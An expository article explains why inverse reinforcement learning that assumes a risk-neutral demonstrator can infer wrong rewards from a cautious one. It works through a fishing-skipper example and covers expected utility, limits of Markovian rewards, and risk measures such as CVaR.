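# Risk-Averse Demonstrators and Inverse Reinforcement Learning

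## Markov decision processes, inverse reinforcement learning and risk aversion

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a reward, which represents what someone wants, from a record of what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a known reward and searches for behaviour that maximises it. Economists have worked on much the same problem as IRL for decades under other names. The uses Kang (2026) lists in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* include recovering workers' preferences from the jobs they accept, measuring how doctors trade benefit against risk, and getting a car to drive as an expert driver does.

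Risk aversion is the preference for a sure return over a gamble with the same expected return. People show it when they buy insurance or accept a lower average yield on an investment for a steadier one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, observe that the usual IRL models treat the demonstrator (the person or agent whose behaviour the learner watches) as risk-neutral, meaning that it ranks options by expected return alone. When a cautious demonstrator turns down a gamble, a learner with such a model has to explain the refusal in some other way, most obviously by concluding that the demonstrator dislikes something the gamble leads to.

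### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a) for each step. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a skipper has two steps and starts in the harbour, where she can head inshore or offshore. Heading inshore earns a reward of 1, because she empties some crab pots on the way, and brings her to a bay where fishing earns 3. Heading offshore earns 0 and brings her to either a shoal, where fishing earns 10, or empty water, where fishing earns 0, each with probability 1/2.

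The return G is the total reward along one run. In the harbour, she chooses between going inshore, where G is always 1 + 3 = 4, and going offshore, where G is 10 or 0, each with probability 1/2.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it produces a probability distribution over returns. The expected return is the average of that distribution. For "head inshore" it is 4, and for "head offshore" it is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A policy may also randomise. If the skipper goes offshore with probability q, her expected return is 4(1 − q) + 5q = 4 + q, which is largest at q = 1. A risk-neutral skipper therefore goes offshore every morning.

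A Markovian policy depends only on the current state and time step, while a history-dependent policy may also depend on earlier states and actions. An agent that maximises expected return gains nothing from memory, because some Markovian policy always does at least as well as every other policy. This guarantee no longer holds once the agent cares about risk.

The skipper's trip ends after two steps, so the example doesn't need discounting. Many papers instead let the process run forever and multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, to keep the total finite.

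### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) defines IRL as learning the reward function that underlies an MDP, given the system's dynamics and an expert's behaviour. The learner's data are typically a log of states, actions and next states. As Kang notes, the log doesn't record rewards, which is what makes the problem an inverse one. In the harbour example, the learner might have the chart, the odds of meeting a shoal, and a record of the skipper heading inshore forty mornings in a row, but no data on what the trips are worth to her.

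A learner can infer reward from behaviour only by assuming some link between them. The simplest assumption is that the behaviour is exactly optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the demonstrator follows an optimal policy and worked out the set of all rewards under which that policy is optimal. This set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. This is the simplest case of partial identifiability, in which even perfect knowledge of the behaviour leaves more than one candidate reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the search by treating the expert as trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features, so that only the weights had to be found. For the skipper, these features might be crates landed and hours at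 sea.

Real demonstrators slip, so many methods allow for noise. A common rule makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

Q(s, a) is roughly the expected return from taking action a in state s and continuing from there, and the denominator sums over all actions available in s. With Q equal to 5 offshore and 4 inshore, the rule sends the skipper offshore about 73 per cent of the time and inshore about 27 per cent. One inshore trip is therefore weak evidence against a noisy risk-neutral skipper, but forty in a row would be very strong evidence, at least while the learner holds those two values fixed.

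This rule has two explanations. In the one common in machine learning, the agent maximises expected return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. In the one economists use, the agent always picks the best action, but each action's value includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang shows that, with suitable scaling, both explanations lead to the same equations and choice probabilities, so an observer cannot tell them apart from states and actions alone.

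Lazzati and Metelli list further variants, including demonstrators who fall short of the optimum by no more than a small margin and demonstrators who do the best they can within constraints. The demonstrator's objective is expected return in all of these variants, but how well she maximises it differs.

### Expected utility and the shape of caution

Expected utility theory gives the standard account of choice under risk. Each outcome x has a utility U(x), and the value of a gamble is the average of the utilities, weighted by probability:

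EU = Σ p(x) U(x)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* recounts an example that Bernoulli gave in 1738. A lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought buying it could be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper. The odds and prizes are the same for both men, so the difference must lie in how much the money is worth to each of them.

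In a decision process, utility applies to the whole return G, and the agent maximises the expectation of U(G). If the skipper's utility function is U(G) = √G, the sure 4 has utility √4 = 2 and the gamble has expected utility ½ × √10 + ½ × √0 ≈ 1.58. She now heads inshore, though the gamble still has the higher expected return.

The choice reverses because √G is concave. A function is concave when the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Under √G, each extra unit of money or fish adds less utility than the one before. Going from 0 to 4 adds 2 units of utility, while the longer step from 4 to 10 adds only 1.16. An agent with a concave U values getting a gamble's average outcome for sure at least as highly as the gamble itself. A straight-line U makes the agent risk-neutral, and a convex one, such as G², makes it risk-seeking.

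The certainty equivalent measures this caution as the sure return that the agent values as much as the gamble. For the square-root skipper, it solves √c = ½√10, which gives c = 2.5. She would therefore give up as much as half of the gamble's expected return of 5 to avoid the uncertainty. For a risk-neutral skipper, the certainty equivalent is 5.

Multiplying U by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the agent's choices, so √G and 3√G + 7 describe the same preferences. Changing the curvature of U can change those choices. For example, G and √G rank all guaranteed returns in the same order but lead to different choices about the gamble. A learner that knows only how someone ranks guaranteed returns therefore does not know how that person will gamble.

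The usual justification for assuming that people's choices fit such a formula is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Under this theorem, anyone whose preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expectation of some U. The person must be able to compare every pair of gambles, and the preferences must be transitive, continuous and independent. Independence means that if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion does not reverse the preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theorem and its axioms in its entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Lazzati and Metelli rely on this result when they apply U to the return, because choosing a policy amounts to choosing a gamble over returns.

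Expected utility theory does not distinguish between two motives for avoiding risk, though. The same encyclopedia entry describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for sure to a coin-flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants a very large upside before giving up a guaranteed minimum. The theory has to describe both with a concave U, even though their feelings about coffee are different. The skipper's √G could likewise come from a small cold store or from a dislike of uncertainty as such. Risk measures and prospect theory are attempts to represent the attitude to risk in other ways.

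### Two accounts of the same choice

The learner has seen the skipper turn down the gamble. It can explain her choice in two ways, both of which assume that she maximises something.

| | Reward-only hypothesis | Reward-and-utility hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator maximises | E[Σ r′], for some reward r′ | E[U(Σ r)], for a reward r and a utility function U |
| Why the skipper heads inshore | r′ includes a dislike of open water, say a cost of 2 for heading offshore, which makes the comparison 4 against 3 | r counts only the catch and U is √G, which makes the comparison 2 against 1.58 |
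| What the learner may have to find | r′ | r, U, or both |

When U is a straight line, the reward-and-utility hypothesis reduces to ordinary IRL with r′ = r. The two can differ only when U is curved and some transitions are uncertain. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if every transition is certain, maximising E[U(Σ r)] and maximising E[Σ r] give the same policies. Their U always increases with the return, so the run with the largest return also has the largest utility. If heading offshore always led to the shoal, the square-root skipper would go offshore and bring home 10, just as a risk-neutral skipper would.

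In the harbour example, the reward-only hypothesis can reproduce the other one by building the curvature of U into r′. Let r′ be 0 on the first step, then 2 for fishing in the bay, √10 at the shoal and 0 in empty water. The expected totals are then 2 for the bay and 1.58 for the shoal, the same as the expected utilities from before, and the two hypotheses give the same value to every policy the skipper could follow.

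The trick works because the harbour process is a tree, in which no two routes meet and each final reward belongs to only one history. Suppose instead that the skipper may or may not have landed 9 before reaching the same harbour. With nothing landed, she compares a utility of 2 for the sure option inshore with an expected utility of 1.58 for the gamble offshore, and heads inshore. With 9 landed, she compares √13 ≈ 3.61 with ½√19 + ½√9 ≈ 3.68, and heads offshore. She switches when the earlier catch exceeds 2.25, so her best policy now depends on the reward she has already collected. An additive r′ cannot reproduce this switch, because the reward for the earlier catch adds the same amount to both options and leaves the comparison unchanged.

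Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that in endless processes with a discount factor of at least 0.5, if two reward functions rank every conceivable run in the same order by return, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Therefore, if G is a non-trivial return, no step-by-step reward has a return equal to √G or to any other standard risk-averse transformation of G. The theorem covers all runs, including those that a particular environment rules out, and they acknowledge an exception for tree-shaped processes, where a substitute reward can be built. They set that exception aside because building the substitute takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and because it no longer induces the same behaviour in a different environment.

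So the two hypotheses differ, but telling them apart from data is harder because r′ can be almost anything. Skalse and Abate also point out that for any fixed, deterministic Markovian policy, some ordinary reward makes that policy optimal. One such reward is 1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. We can therefore never refute the reward-only hypothesis by watching a skipper head inshore every morning from one harbour with nothing landed beforehand.

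Lazzati and Metelli separate three tasks for a learner: finding U when r is known, finding r when U is known, and finding both. Standard IRL is the second task with U assumed to be a straight line. They call the third the most interesting and challenging because it assumes the least, and they concentrate on the first as a step towards it. In the third task, the learner has to use only the skipper's choices to decide how much of her caution comes from her taste in fishing grounds and how much from her attitude to risk.

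## Errors from assuming that a cautious demonstrator is risk-neutral

A risk-neutral learner can always find some reward that explains what the skipper does when she sails from one harbour. Errors appear when someone uses that reward to predict her behaviour elsewhere, or to act for her there. A small example proves that the prediction can fail however much data the learner has.

### Two environments and one inequality

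In a simpler harbour without the crab pots, a visit to the bay earns 4, the shoal 10 and empty water 0. In environment A, the skipper makes one trip. Heading inshore takes her to the bay for certain, and heading offshore takes her to the shoal or to empty water with equal probability. Her utility is still the square root of her return, so she heads inshore, where her expected utility is 2, rather than offshore, where it is about 1.58.

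The learner knows the odds and sees her choice, but it has to work out the rewards. Let r′(4), r′(10) and r′(0) be the rewards it assigns to the three places, labelled by what they really earn. If the skipper maximises expected reward and strictly prefers the bay, then

r′(4) > ½ r′(10) + ½ r′(0), or equivalently 2r′(4) > r′(10) + r′(0).

The real rewards violate this inequality, because 2 × 4 is less than 10 + 0. Rescaling them or adding the same constant to all three doesn't change that, so the learner must infer rewards that differ from the demonstrator's by more than a scale factor and a constant.

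Environment B has no randomness. The skipper chooses between two routes, one that visits the shoal on the first day and empty water on the second, and one that visits the bay on both days. The learner compares r′(10) + r′(0) with 2r′(4), the two sides of the inequality it has already accepted, and predicts two days in the bay. The real skipper chooses the shoal route, as would anyone whose utility rises with the return, because its total is 10 and the bay route's is 8.

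| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The bay for certain, or an even chance of the shoal or empty water | The bay twice, or the shoal and then empty water |
| The skipper compares | 2 with 1.58 | √8 ≈ 2.83 with √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| The skipper chooses | The bay | The shoal and then empty water |
| The risk-neutral learner predicts | The bay | The bay twice |

Every reward that fits the behaviour in A gives the wrong answer in B. A better prior over rewards or more data from A would not fix this, because the learner would still be choosing among those rewards. If the learner allows that the skipper may have been indifferent in A, the inequality becomes "at least as great", and the learner can at best predict indifference in B.

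Allowing for noise doesn't correct the error either. Suppose the skipper follows the exponential choice rule with expected utility in place of expected return. She then heads inshore in A about 60 per cent of the time. A learner with a noisy risk-neutral model infers from this a gap of 0.42 between r′(4) and the average of r′(10) and r′(0). In B the gap doubles, so the learner predicts that she will take the bay route about 70 per cent of the time, but she takes it about 42 per cent of the time.

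The loss in this example is only 2 out of 10, but it can be much larger. If the shoal earns 399 and she reaches it only one time in ten, her expected utility offshore is 0.1 × √399, just under the utility of 2 she gets from a certain 4, so she still prefers the bay. Any reward that explains this choice under risk neutrality must satisfy 10r′(4) > r′(399) + 9r′(0). Suppose the learner then has to choose, with no randomness, between ten days in the bay and one day at the shoal plus nine in empty water. It chooses the bay and collects 40, where the skipper would have collected 399.

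The proof assumes that rewards add up across days, that the second day counts as much as the first, and that a place has the same reward whenever she visits it. Discounting weakens the conclusion, because only some of the rewards that fit A then lead to the wrong prediction. With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner compares r′(10) + 0.9r′(0) with 1.9r′(4) in B. Rewards of 7, 4 and 0 for the shoal, the bay and empty water fit A and give the wrong prediction, 7 against 7.6. Rewards of 7.9, 4 and 0 also fit A but happen to give the right one, 7.9 against 7.6.

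Attaching part of the reward to the journey can have a similar effect. A learner might keep the true catches and explain the choice in A by a penalty of 2 for heading offshore. If each day in B is a separate trip, the penalty applies twice and the offshore route totals 6 against 8 for the other route, so the learner still gets B wrong. If one outing covers both offshore stops, the penalty applies once and the routes tie at 8. A penalty of 1.5 would also fit A, and it would give the right answer in the single-outing version of B.

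### Why a cleverer reward does not help

The learner can match the cautious skipper's choices between certain outcomes or her choices between gambles, but no single reward does both in every environment. Environment B rules out such a reward for one pair of choices, and Skalse and Abate's theorem about Markovian rewards extends this result to endless discounted processes. To predict her correctly whenever nothing is random, a substitute reward has to rank all runs as her own return ranks them. For discount factors of at least 0.5, its return must then be a positive multiple of hers plus a constant. An agent that maximises the expectation of such a return is risk-neutral about her catch, so it takes the gamble in A.

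Skalse and Abate spell out what this means for the utility functions that economists use most. With a as a constant that sets the degree of caution, no Markovian reward has a return equal to any of the following functions of a non-trivial return G:

- the exponential utility −exp(−aG);
- the power utility G^(1−a), which includes the skipper's square root;
- the logarithmic utility ln G;
- the quadratic utility G − aG², for returns small enough that it is still rising.

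Suppose a day's fishing earns either 1 or 0 and the discount factor is 0.5. The return is 1 for a catch on the first day only, 0.5 for a catch on the second day only, 1.5 for catches on both days, and 0 for no catch. Any reward that adds up step by step must give "both" and "neither" the same combined return as "first only" and "second only". The square roots of these returns do not have this property, since √1.5 + √0 ≈ 1.22 while √1 + √0.5 ≈ 1.71, so no such reward can reproduce them. Other strictly concave functions fail in the same way.

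The theorem is stronger than this because it assumes only that two rewards rank the runs in the same order. Its proof counts how often each run uses each state-action pair, discounting later uses, so the return is a weighted sum of the counts. For runs that mix only two pairs, these counts lie on a line between "always the first pair" and "always the second". When the discount factor is at least 0.5, every point on that line corresponds to a run. At exactly 0.5, choosing when to use the first pair amounts to choosing the binary digits of a number. Two rewards that rank all runs the same way must also tie on the same runs. Because the lines have no gaps, there are enough ties to ensure that one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other.

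When the discount factor is below 0.5, all the later steps together weigh less than the first step, which leaves gaps in the range of achievable returns and breaks the proof. Skalse and Abate do not know whether the theorem itself also fails in that case. The restriction matters little in practice, because discount factors are typically 0.9 or more.

They also offer an intuition based on memory, that a cautious agent may choose differently after a good start, like the skipper with 9 already landed. But memory can't be the whole explanation. Under exponential utility without discounting, exp(−a(x + y)) equals exp(−ax) × exp(−ay), so the reward already collected multiplies the value of every option by the same factor and doesn't affect the choice. A skipper with this utility and a = 0.2 needs no memory, yet she refuses the gamble in A and takes the larger total in B, so no reward that fits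 her choice in A predicts her choice in B.

Environment A falls under the exception for tree-shaped processes because its payoffs come only at the end and only one route leads to each end point. The substitute rewards from the original harbour (2 for the bay, √10 for the shoal and 0 for empty water) therefore still work in Environment A.

In B, the same rewards add up to 4 for two days in the bay and 3.16 for the other route, so they give the wrong prediction. A designer could correct this by lowering the reward for a second day in the bay to √8 − 2 ≈ 0.83, but applying that reward requires knowing that she spent the first day there. A third environment would need different rewards again.

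### A simulated test with pedestrians

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu et al., 2026) tests a version of this problem with a simulated robot that moves among pedestrians. The learners were trained on comparisons between pairs of actions instead of demonstrations, but they still had to separate what a person values from how that person treats uncertainty.

In each scene, the robot could choose among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Tung and colleagues simulated each action 50 times to get a distribution of outcomes. They described each outcome by five features: the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far the robot made pedestrians deviate, its progress to the goal, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions. The true reward was a weighted sum of these features, with the largest weights on progress (0.30) and collisions (−0.25).

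Artificial teachers then compared the actions, with some noise in their answers. One teacher averaged the reward over outcomes. The others followed cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people overweight rare events and feel losses more strongly than gains. One of these used parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated from human choices, and another, the "strong" version, used more extreme values.

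Two learners received the comparisons. The "expected-utility" learner assumed that the teacher averages a weighted sum of the features and is therefore risk-neutral about reward. The prospect-theory learner estimated the reward weights and the teacher's risk parameters together. Tung and colleagues measured regret on new scenes as the difference in value between the true teacher model's action and the learned model's action.

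With the prospect-theory teachers, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily with more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. With the averaging teacher, however, the expected-utility learner had the lowest regret. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters, which give it flexibility it does not need and can make it use data less efficiently.

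The strong profile shows why it is hard to reproduce the teacher's attitude to risk with one reward weight. If a collision is the worst possible outcome and has a 2 per cent probability, the teacher weights it as if the probability were about 14 per cent. A risk-neutral learner can imitate this by making a collision about seven times as bad, before any allowance for loss aversion. At a probability of 50 per cent, however, the teacher's weight is only about 43 per cent, so a sevenfold penalty is far too large. No single penalty fits both cases, however many comparisons the learner receives.

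The results are weaker evidence about people than about the algorithms. The study had no human subjects, and in each condition the better learner was the one whose assumptions matched the teacher that generated the data. The regret curves alone also do not show how badly the expected-utility learner distorted the reward, because a learner that recovered the weights perfectly could still choose a different action if it treated risk differently. The curves average only five random seeds, and Tung and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

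### How sensitive reward learning is to a wrong model

Assuming that a cautious demonstrator is risk-neutral is only one way for a learner's model of the demonstrator to be wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyzes more generally how wrong such a model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. It measures the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 when the rankings agree and 1 when they are opposite, and it is close to 0.5 for almost all pairs of rewards.

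Skalse and Abate found an exact condition for the standard noisy models. Such a model is robust to a demonstrator, up to a given error, only if she behaves just as the model would predict for some reward within that error of her own. The condition covers every kind of misspecification. They do not work through risk aversion separately, but environment A shows how large the error can be. Policies there differ only in the probability q of heading offshore. The expected return under the skipper's real reward is 4 + q, which rises with q, while the expected return under any reward that satisfies the learner's inequality falls with q. Any such reward therefore ranks the policies in the opposite order to the real one, so the distance between the two rewards is 1, the largest possible.

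A tiny error in the observed behaviour can also ruin the guarantee. If any reward and its exact opposite are both shrunk towards zero, a noisy agent behaves almost at random under either, so the two produce nearly the same behaviour despite representing opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that requiring rewards to have a fixed size does not remove the problem. This affects ordinary data too, because a learner that estimates a policy from a finite number of observations always gets it slightly wrong.

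An error in the discount factor can have the same result. Suppose an agent can travel to its destination directly or through a halfway point. If the reward for reaching the halfway point rises by 0.95x and the reward for the next step falls by x, the two changes cancel under a discount factor of 0.95. Behaviour stays the same, so the learner cannot rule out any value of x. With a factor of 0.94, the route through the halfway point gains 0.01x. If x is 1,000, the gain is 10, which may be enough to reverse the choice.

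Their example for wrong transition probabilities is closer to the skipper's case, since it also switches between a random and a deterministic environment. An agent that tries to go right on a slippery grid moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for any of these moves. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery grid, and with matching values in the other directions they lead to identical behaviour. Without the slipperiness, the first reward function favours going right while the second favours going left.

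Ignoring curvature in U can make the learner rank policies incorrectly, because curvature changes the value of a gamble relative to a guaranteed return, and no rescaling of the reward can undo that. Misjudging how noisy the demonstrator is, by contrast, only changes the scale of the recovered reward, so the learner still ranks all policies correctly.

These theorems describe the worst case, which limits what they imply for practice. A single pair of rewards can make a model count as non-robust, even if the model works well for most rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that a learner might do better if it considered only simple or otherwise plausible rewards, provided that the true one is among them. But this would not help in the harbour example, even though the example has only three places and no unusual numbers, because all the candidate rewards fail.

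There is also some evidence that better models reduce the error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) with many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved. This gradual improvement, which worst-case theorems cannot establish, is the main practical reason to model risk even when the model will be imperfect.

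### When the mistake does little harm

If the learner has the right reward, the mistake does not affect predictions in settings without randomness, as the proof by Lazzati and Metelli implies. The error also shrinks quickly as the possible returns move closer together. The skipper with square-root utility values an even chance of 5 or 3 at about 3.94, only 0.06 less than its average. For an even chance of 4.5 or 3.5, the difference is below 0.02. A risk-neutral model will mispredict her choice only if the alternative falls between her valuation and the average, a gap that widens to 2.5 for the gamble between 10 and 0.

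Assuming risk neutrality causes little error when the returns differ little, or when the demonstrator cares little about the rare cases in which they differ a lot. A low probability of surprise is not enough to keep the error small. Collisions were rare in Tung and colleagues' motivating case, but people may give them far more weight than their probability suggests.

When outcomes in the training data are nearly certain, the learner can infer the reward correctly but still mispredict choices that involve risk. If it sees the skipper take the total of 10 in B, it correctly concludes that r′(10) + r′(0) > 2r′(4), so environments like B are useful for testing what she values. But if the learner still assumes risk-neutrality, it will predict that she gambles in A.

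The purpose of learning matters too. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, where the inferred reward only has to help reproduce the behaviour, from attempts to find out what someone wants. A false reward may be good enough for imitation in the same environment. The rewards that a risk-neutral learner infers in A are as far from the skipper's as possible on Skalse and Abate's distance scale, yet heading inshore, as she does, is optimal under all of them.

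The choice of candidate reward function matters even if the odds change only modestly. The real skipper starts going offshore once the chance of finding the shoal exceeds about 63 per cent. A learner that keeps the true catches but subtracts a penalty of 2 for heading offshore would switch at 60 per cent, which is nearly right. A penalty of 7 fits the original behaviour equally well, but with it the learner would never go offshore, even if it were certain to find the shoal.

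A learner that only needs to copy the expert can use behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to take the same action as the expert in each state. This requires neither a reward nor an assumption about her attitude to risk. Methods that infer a reward from her behaviour do need such an assumption. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) point out in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods work mainly with expected returns. Such methods can miss the difference between two random rewards with the same average but different spreads, although a cautious expert may respond to it.

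Copying the demonstrator can also go wrong when her caution depends on past reward. Suppose the skipper has already landed either 9 or nothing, with equal probability, when she reaches the harbour. She heads offshore if she has landed 9 and inshore if she has landed nothing, for an average utility of 2.84. A learner whose record leaves out the earlier catch sees her go each way half the time. If it copies those frequencies regardless of the catch, its average utility is 2.72, which is worse than the 2.80 it would get by always heading inshore. Lazzati and Metelli construct a process with a maximum reward of 1 per step in which even the best Markovian policy falls 0.5 short of the optimum. Adding the accumulated reward to the state would let a Markovian policy reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, but they warn that the number of states can then grow exponentially with the length of the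 process.

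## Choosing a model of the demonstrator's attitude to risk

A learner that does not assume risk neutrality needs another model of how the demonstrator treats uncertainty. She may care about the distribution of her total return, about the worst outcomes, or about gains and losses relative to what she expected. The learner can also keep the risk-neutral objective and treat her caution as a failure to maximise it. Each model can explain the skipper's preference for a sure 4 inshore over an even chance of 10 or 0 offshore, but they differ in what they imply about her other choices and in how hard they are to use.

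### A utility of the total return

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the demonstrator considers all policies, including history-dependent ones, and follows one that maximises

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

where H is the number of steps. U can be any continuous function that strictly increases with the return. They scale each reward to lie between 0 and 1 and fix the scale of U by setting U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. The learner doesn't have to decide in advance whether the demonstrator is cautious, bold, or cautious at some levels of return and bold at others.

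If U is curved, what the demonstrator has already earned can change what she does next. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a person chooses between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they arrive with nothing and to gamble if they already have €1,000. Economists call this decreasing risk aversion.

A square-root utility produces this pattern. Suppose the gamble pays off half the time. Someone with nothing prefers the sure €50, which has utility √50 ≈ 7.07, to the gamble, which has expected utility ½√150 ≈ 6.12. Someone with €1,000 prefers the gamble, because its expected utility is ½√1150 + ½√1000 ≈ 32.77 and taking the €50 gives √1050 ≈ 32.40. The preference changes because the square-root curve bends sharply near zero but is almost straight between €1,000 and €1,150. The person with nothing needs a 58 per cent chance of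 the €150 to gamble, while the person with €1,000 needs only 34 per cent, barely more than the one in three above which a risk-neutral person would gamble.

Only the total earned so far matters, not how the person earned it.

Some models apply a utility to each step's reward instead of to the total. This gives a different kind of preference, because a sum of √r over the steps is the return of another reward function. A skipper with that objective dislikes an uneven catch, so she would choose two days in the bay over a day at the shoal and one in empty water, even though nothing is uncertain and her total catch is smaller.

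To see whether people take past earnings into account, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members how they would act in a small MDP with money as the reward. The MDP had four levels, which normally paid €0, €30, €100 and €500 per step. A run started at the €30 level and lasted five steps. At each step, the choices were to stay and collect the normal pay, give up the pay for a one-in-three chance of moving up a level, or collect double pay at a one-in-five risk of dropping a level. Each participant answered 33 questions about what they would do at a given level and step with a given amount already earned.

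Ten of the 15 participants made choices that depended on how much they had already earned, which a risk-neutral model would not predict. The evidence is modest, though, because the participants described their choices without playing the game, they all came from one lab, and they considered only one small MDP. The count also includes any dependence on past earnings, whether more money made people bolder or more timid, and careless answers could look like such dependence.

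Lazzati and Metelli then compared several utility functions by how far each participant's policy fell short of the best achievable expected utility. The average shortfall was 28 per cent with a straight-line utility, 13 per cent with a square root and 45 per cent with a square. Part of this ranking comes from the measure itself, which gives the square root an advantage whatever the person's attitude to risk. Someone who takes half of the largest available sure return falls short by 50 per cent with a straight line, 29 per cent with a square root and 75 per cent with a square.

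Lazzati and Metelli also fitted a separate utility to each participant's answers about one-off gambles, which gave an average shortfall of 22 per cent. They suggest that people can't apply their one-off attitudes consistently over several steps, and that the square root probably suits this MDP too well. A learner therefore can't safely replace demonstrations with a short questionnaire about one-off gambles.

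### Exponential utility

In the special case of exponential utility, −exp(−aG), the certainty equivalent is

c = −(1/a) ln E[exp(−aG)].

With a = 0.2, the skipper values the offshore gamble at 2.83, so she takes the sure 4. She would do the same for any a above about 0.08.

Because the skipper's earlier catch doesn't affect her choice, a planner can ignore past rewards when there is no discounting. With a discount factor γ, a reward at step t is multiplied by γ^t, so she acts as if a had shrunk to aγ^t. Her choice then depends on the time step, though still not on her earlier catch.

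Exponential utility is simple, but it can't produce the switch in the €50 example. It also makes caution depend on the size of the stakes. If all the catches are a tenth as large, the skipper compares a sure 0.4 with a gamble she values at 0.475, so she now goes offshore. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, add that the exponential curve bends the same way over the whole range of outcomes, so it can't describe someone who avoids risk in some situations and seeks it in others.

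They also give an equivalent formula in which the agent imagines that the odds have turned against her. In terms of returns, the certainty equivalent is the lowest value of

E_q[G] + (1/a) KL(q‖p)

over all alternative distributions q. Here p is the real distribution, and KL, the relative entropy, is a penalty that grows as q moves away from p. For the skipper, the lowest value occurs when the chance of the shoal is about 12 per cent. The expected catch is then 1.19 and the penalty is 1.64, which add up to 2.83. Exponential caution is thus equivalent to pessimism about the odds, with a charge for extreme pessimism.

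### Coherent risk measures

Coherent risk measures put a fixed limit on pessimism instead of charging for it. The standard example is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst share α of cases. For a continuous distribution of returns,

CVaR_α(G) = E[G | G ≤ q_α],

where q_α is the level that G stays at or below with probability α. With α = 1, this is the expected return, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return.

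In the skipper's gamble, the worst 80 per cent of cases include the 50 per cent in which she catches nothing and another 30 per cent in which she catches 10. Her average catch in these cases is (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.8 = 3.75, so she prefers the sure 4. She would go offshore only if α were above about 83 per cent.

A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four conditions. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, state them for costs. For a measure V that assigns a value to an uncertain return, they become:

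- if G is at least as large as G′ in every case, then V(G) ≥ V(G′);
- adding a fixed amount c to the return adds c to its value, so V(G + c) = V(G) + c;
- multiplying the return by a positive number λ multiplies its value by λ, so V(λG) = λV(G);
- combining two returns never reduces their total value, so V(G + G′) ≥ V(G) + V(G′).

The last condition reflects the idea that a cautious person should like to diversify. The certainty equivalent for √G satisfies every condition except the one about adding a fixed amount, which is why past earnings matter to a square-root skipper. The certainty equivalent for exponential utility fails the conditions about multiplying and combining. With a = 0.2, doubling the offshore gamble raises its value only from 2.83 to about 3.4. This violates both conditions, because doubling a gamble is the same as combining it with a second one that always pays the same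 amount as the first. Since the value doesn't scale with the stakes, a skipper with exponential utility changes her mind when the stakes shrink. A coherent measure satisfies all four conditions, so neither a fixed sum already earned nor the size of the stakes affects the choice.

When there are finitely many outcomes, a measure is coherent exactly when it can take the form

V(G) = min E_q[G], with q ranging over a set Q of distributions,

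where Q is closed and convex. Singh and colleagues call Q the risk envelope. The agent acts as if the least favourable distribution in Q were the true one. With CVaR at 80 per cent, Q contains every distribution that raises the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 1/0.8. The skipper can therefore raise the chance of empty water from 50 to 62.5 per cent, which leaves 37.5 per cent for the shoal and a value of 3.75. If Q contains only the true distribution, the agent is risk-neutral. If it contains all distributions, she considers only the worst outcome.

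This second reading also covers people who don't know the odds. In Ellsberg's experiment, one urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and another has 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins $10. No utility function for money explains both preferences, because someone who thinks the second urn has fewer red balls must think it has more black ones. Someone whose envelope for the second urn runs from 40 to 60 per cent red would value either bet on that urn at $4 and either bet on the first at $5.

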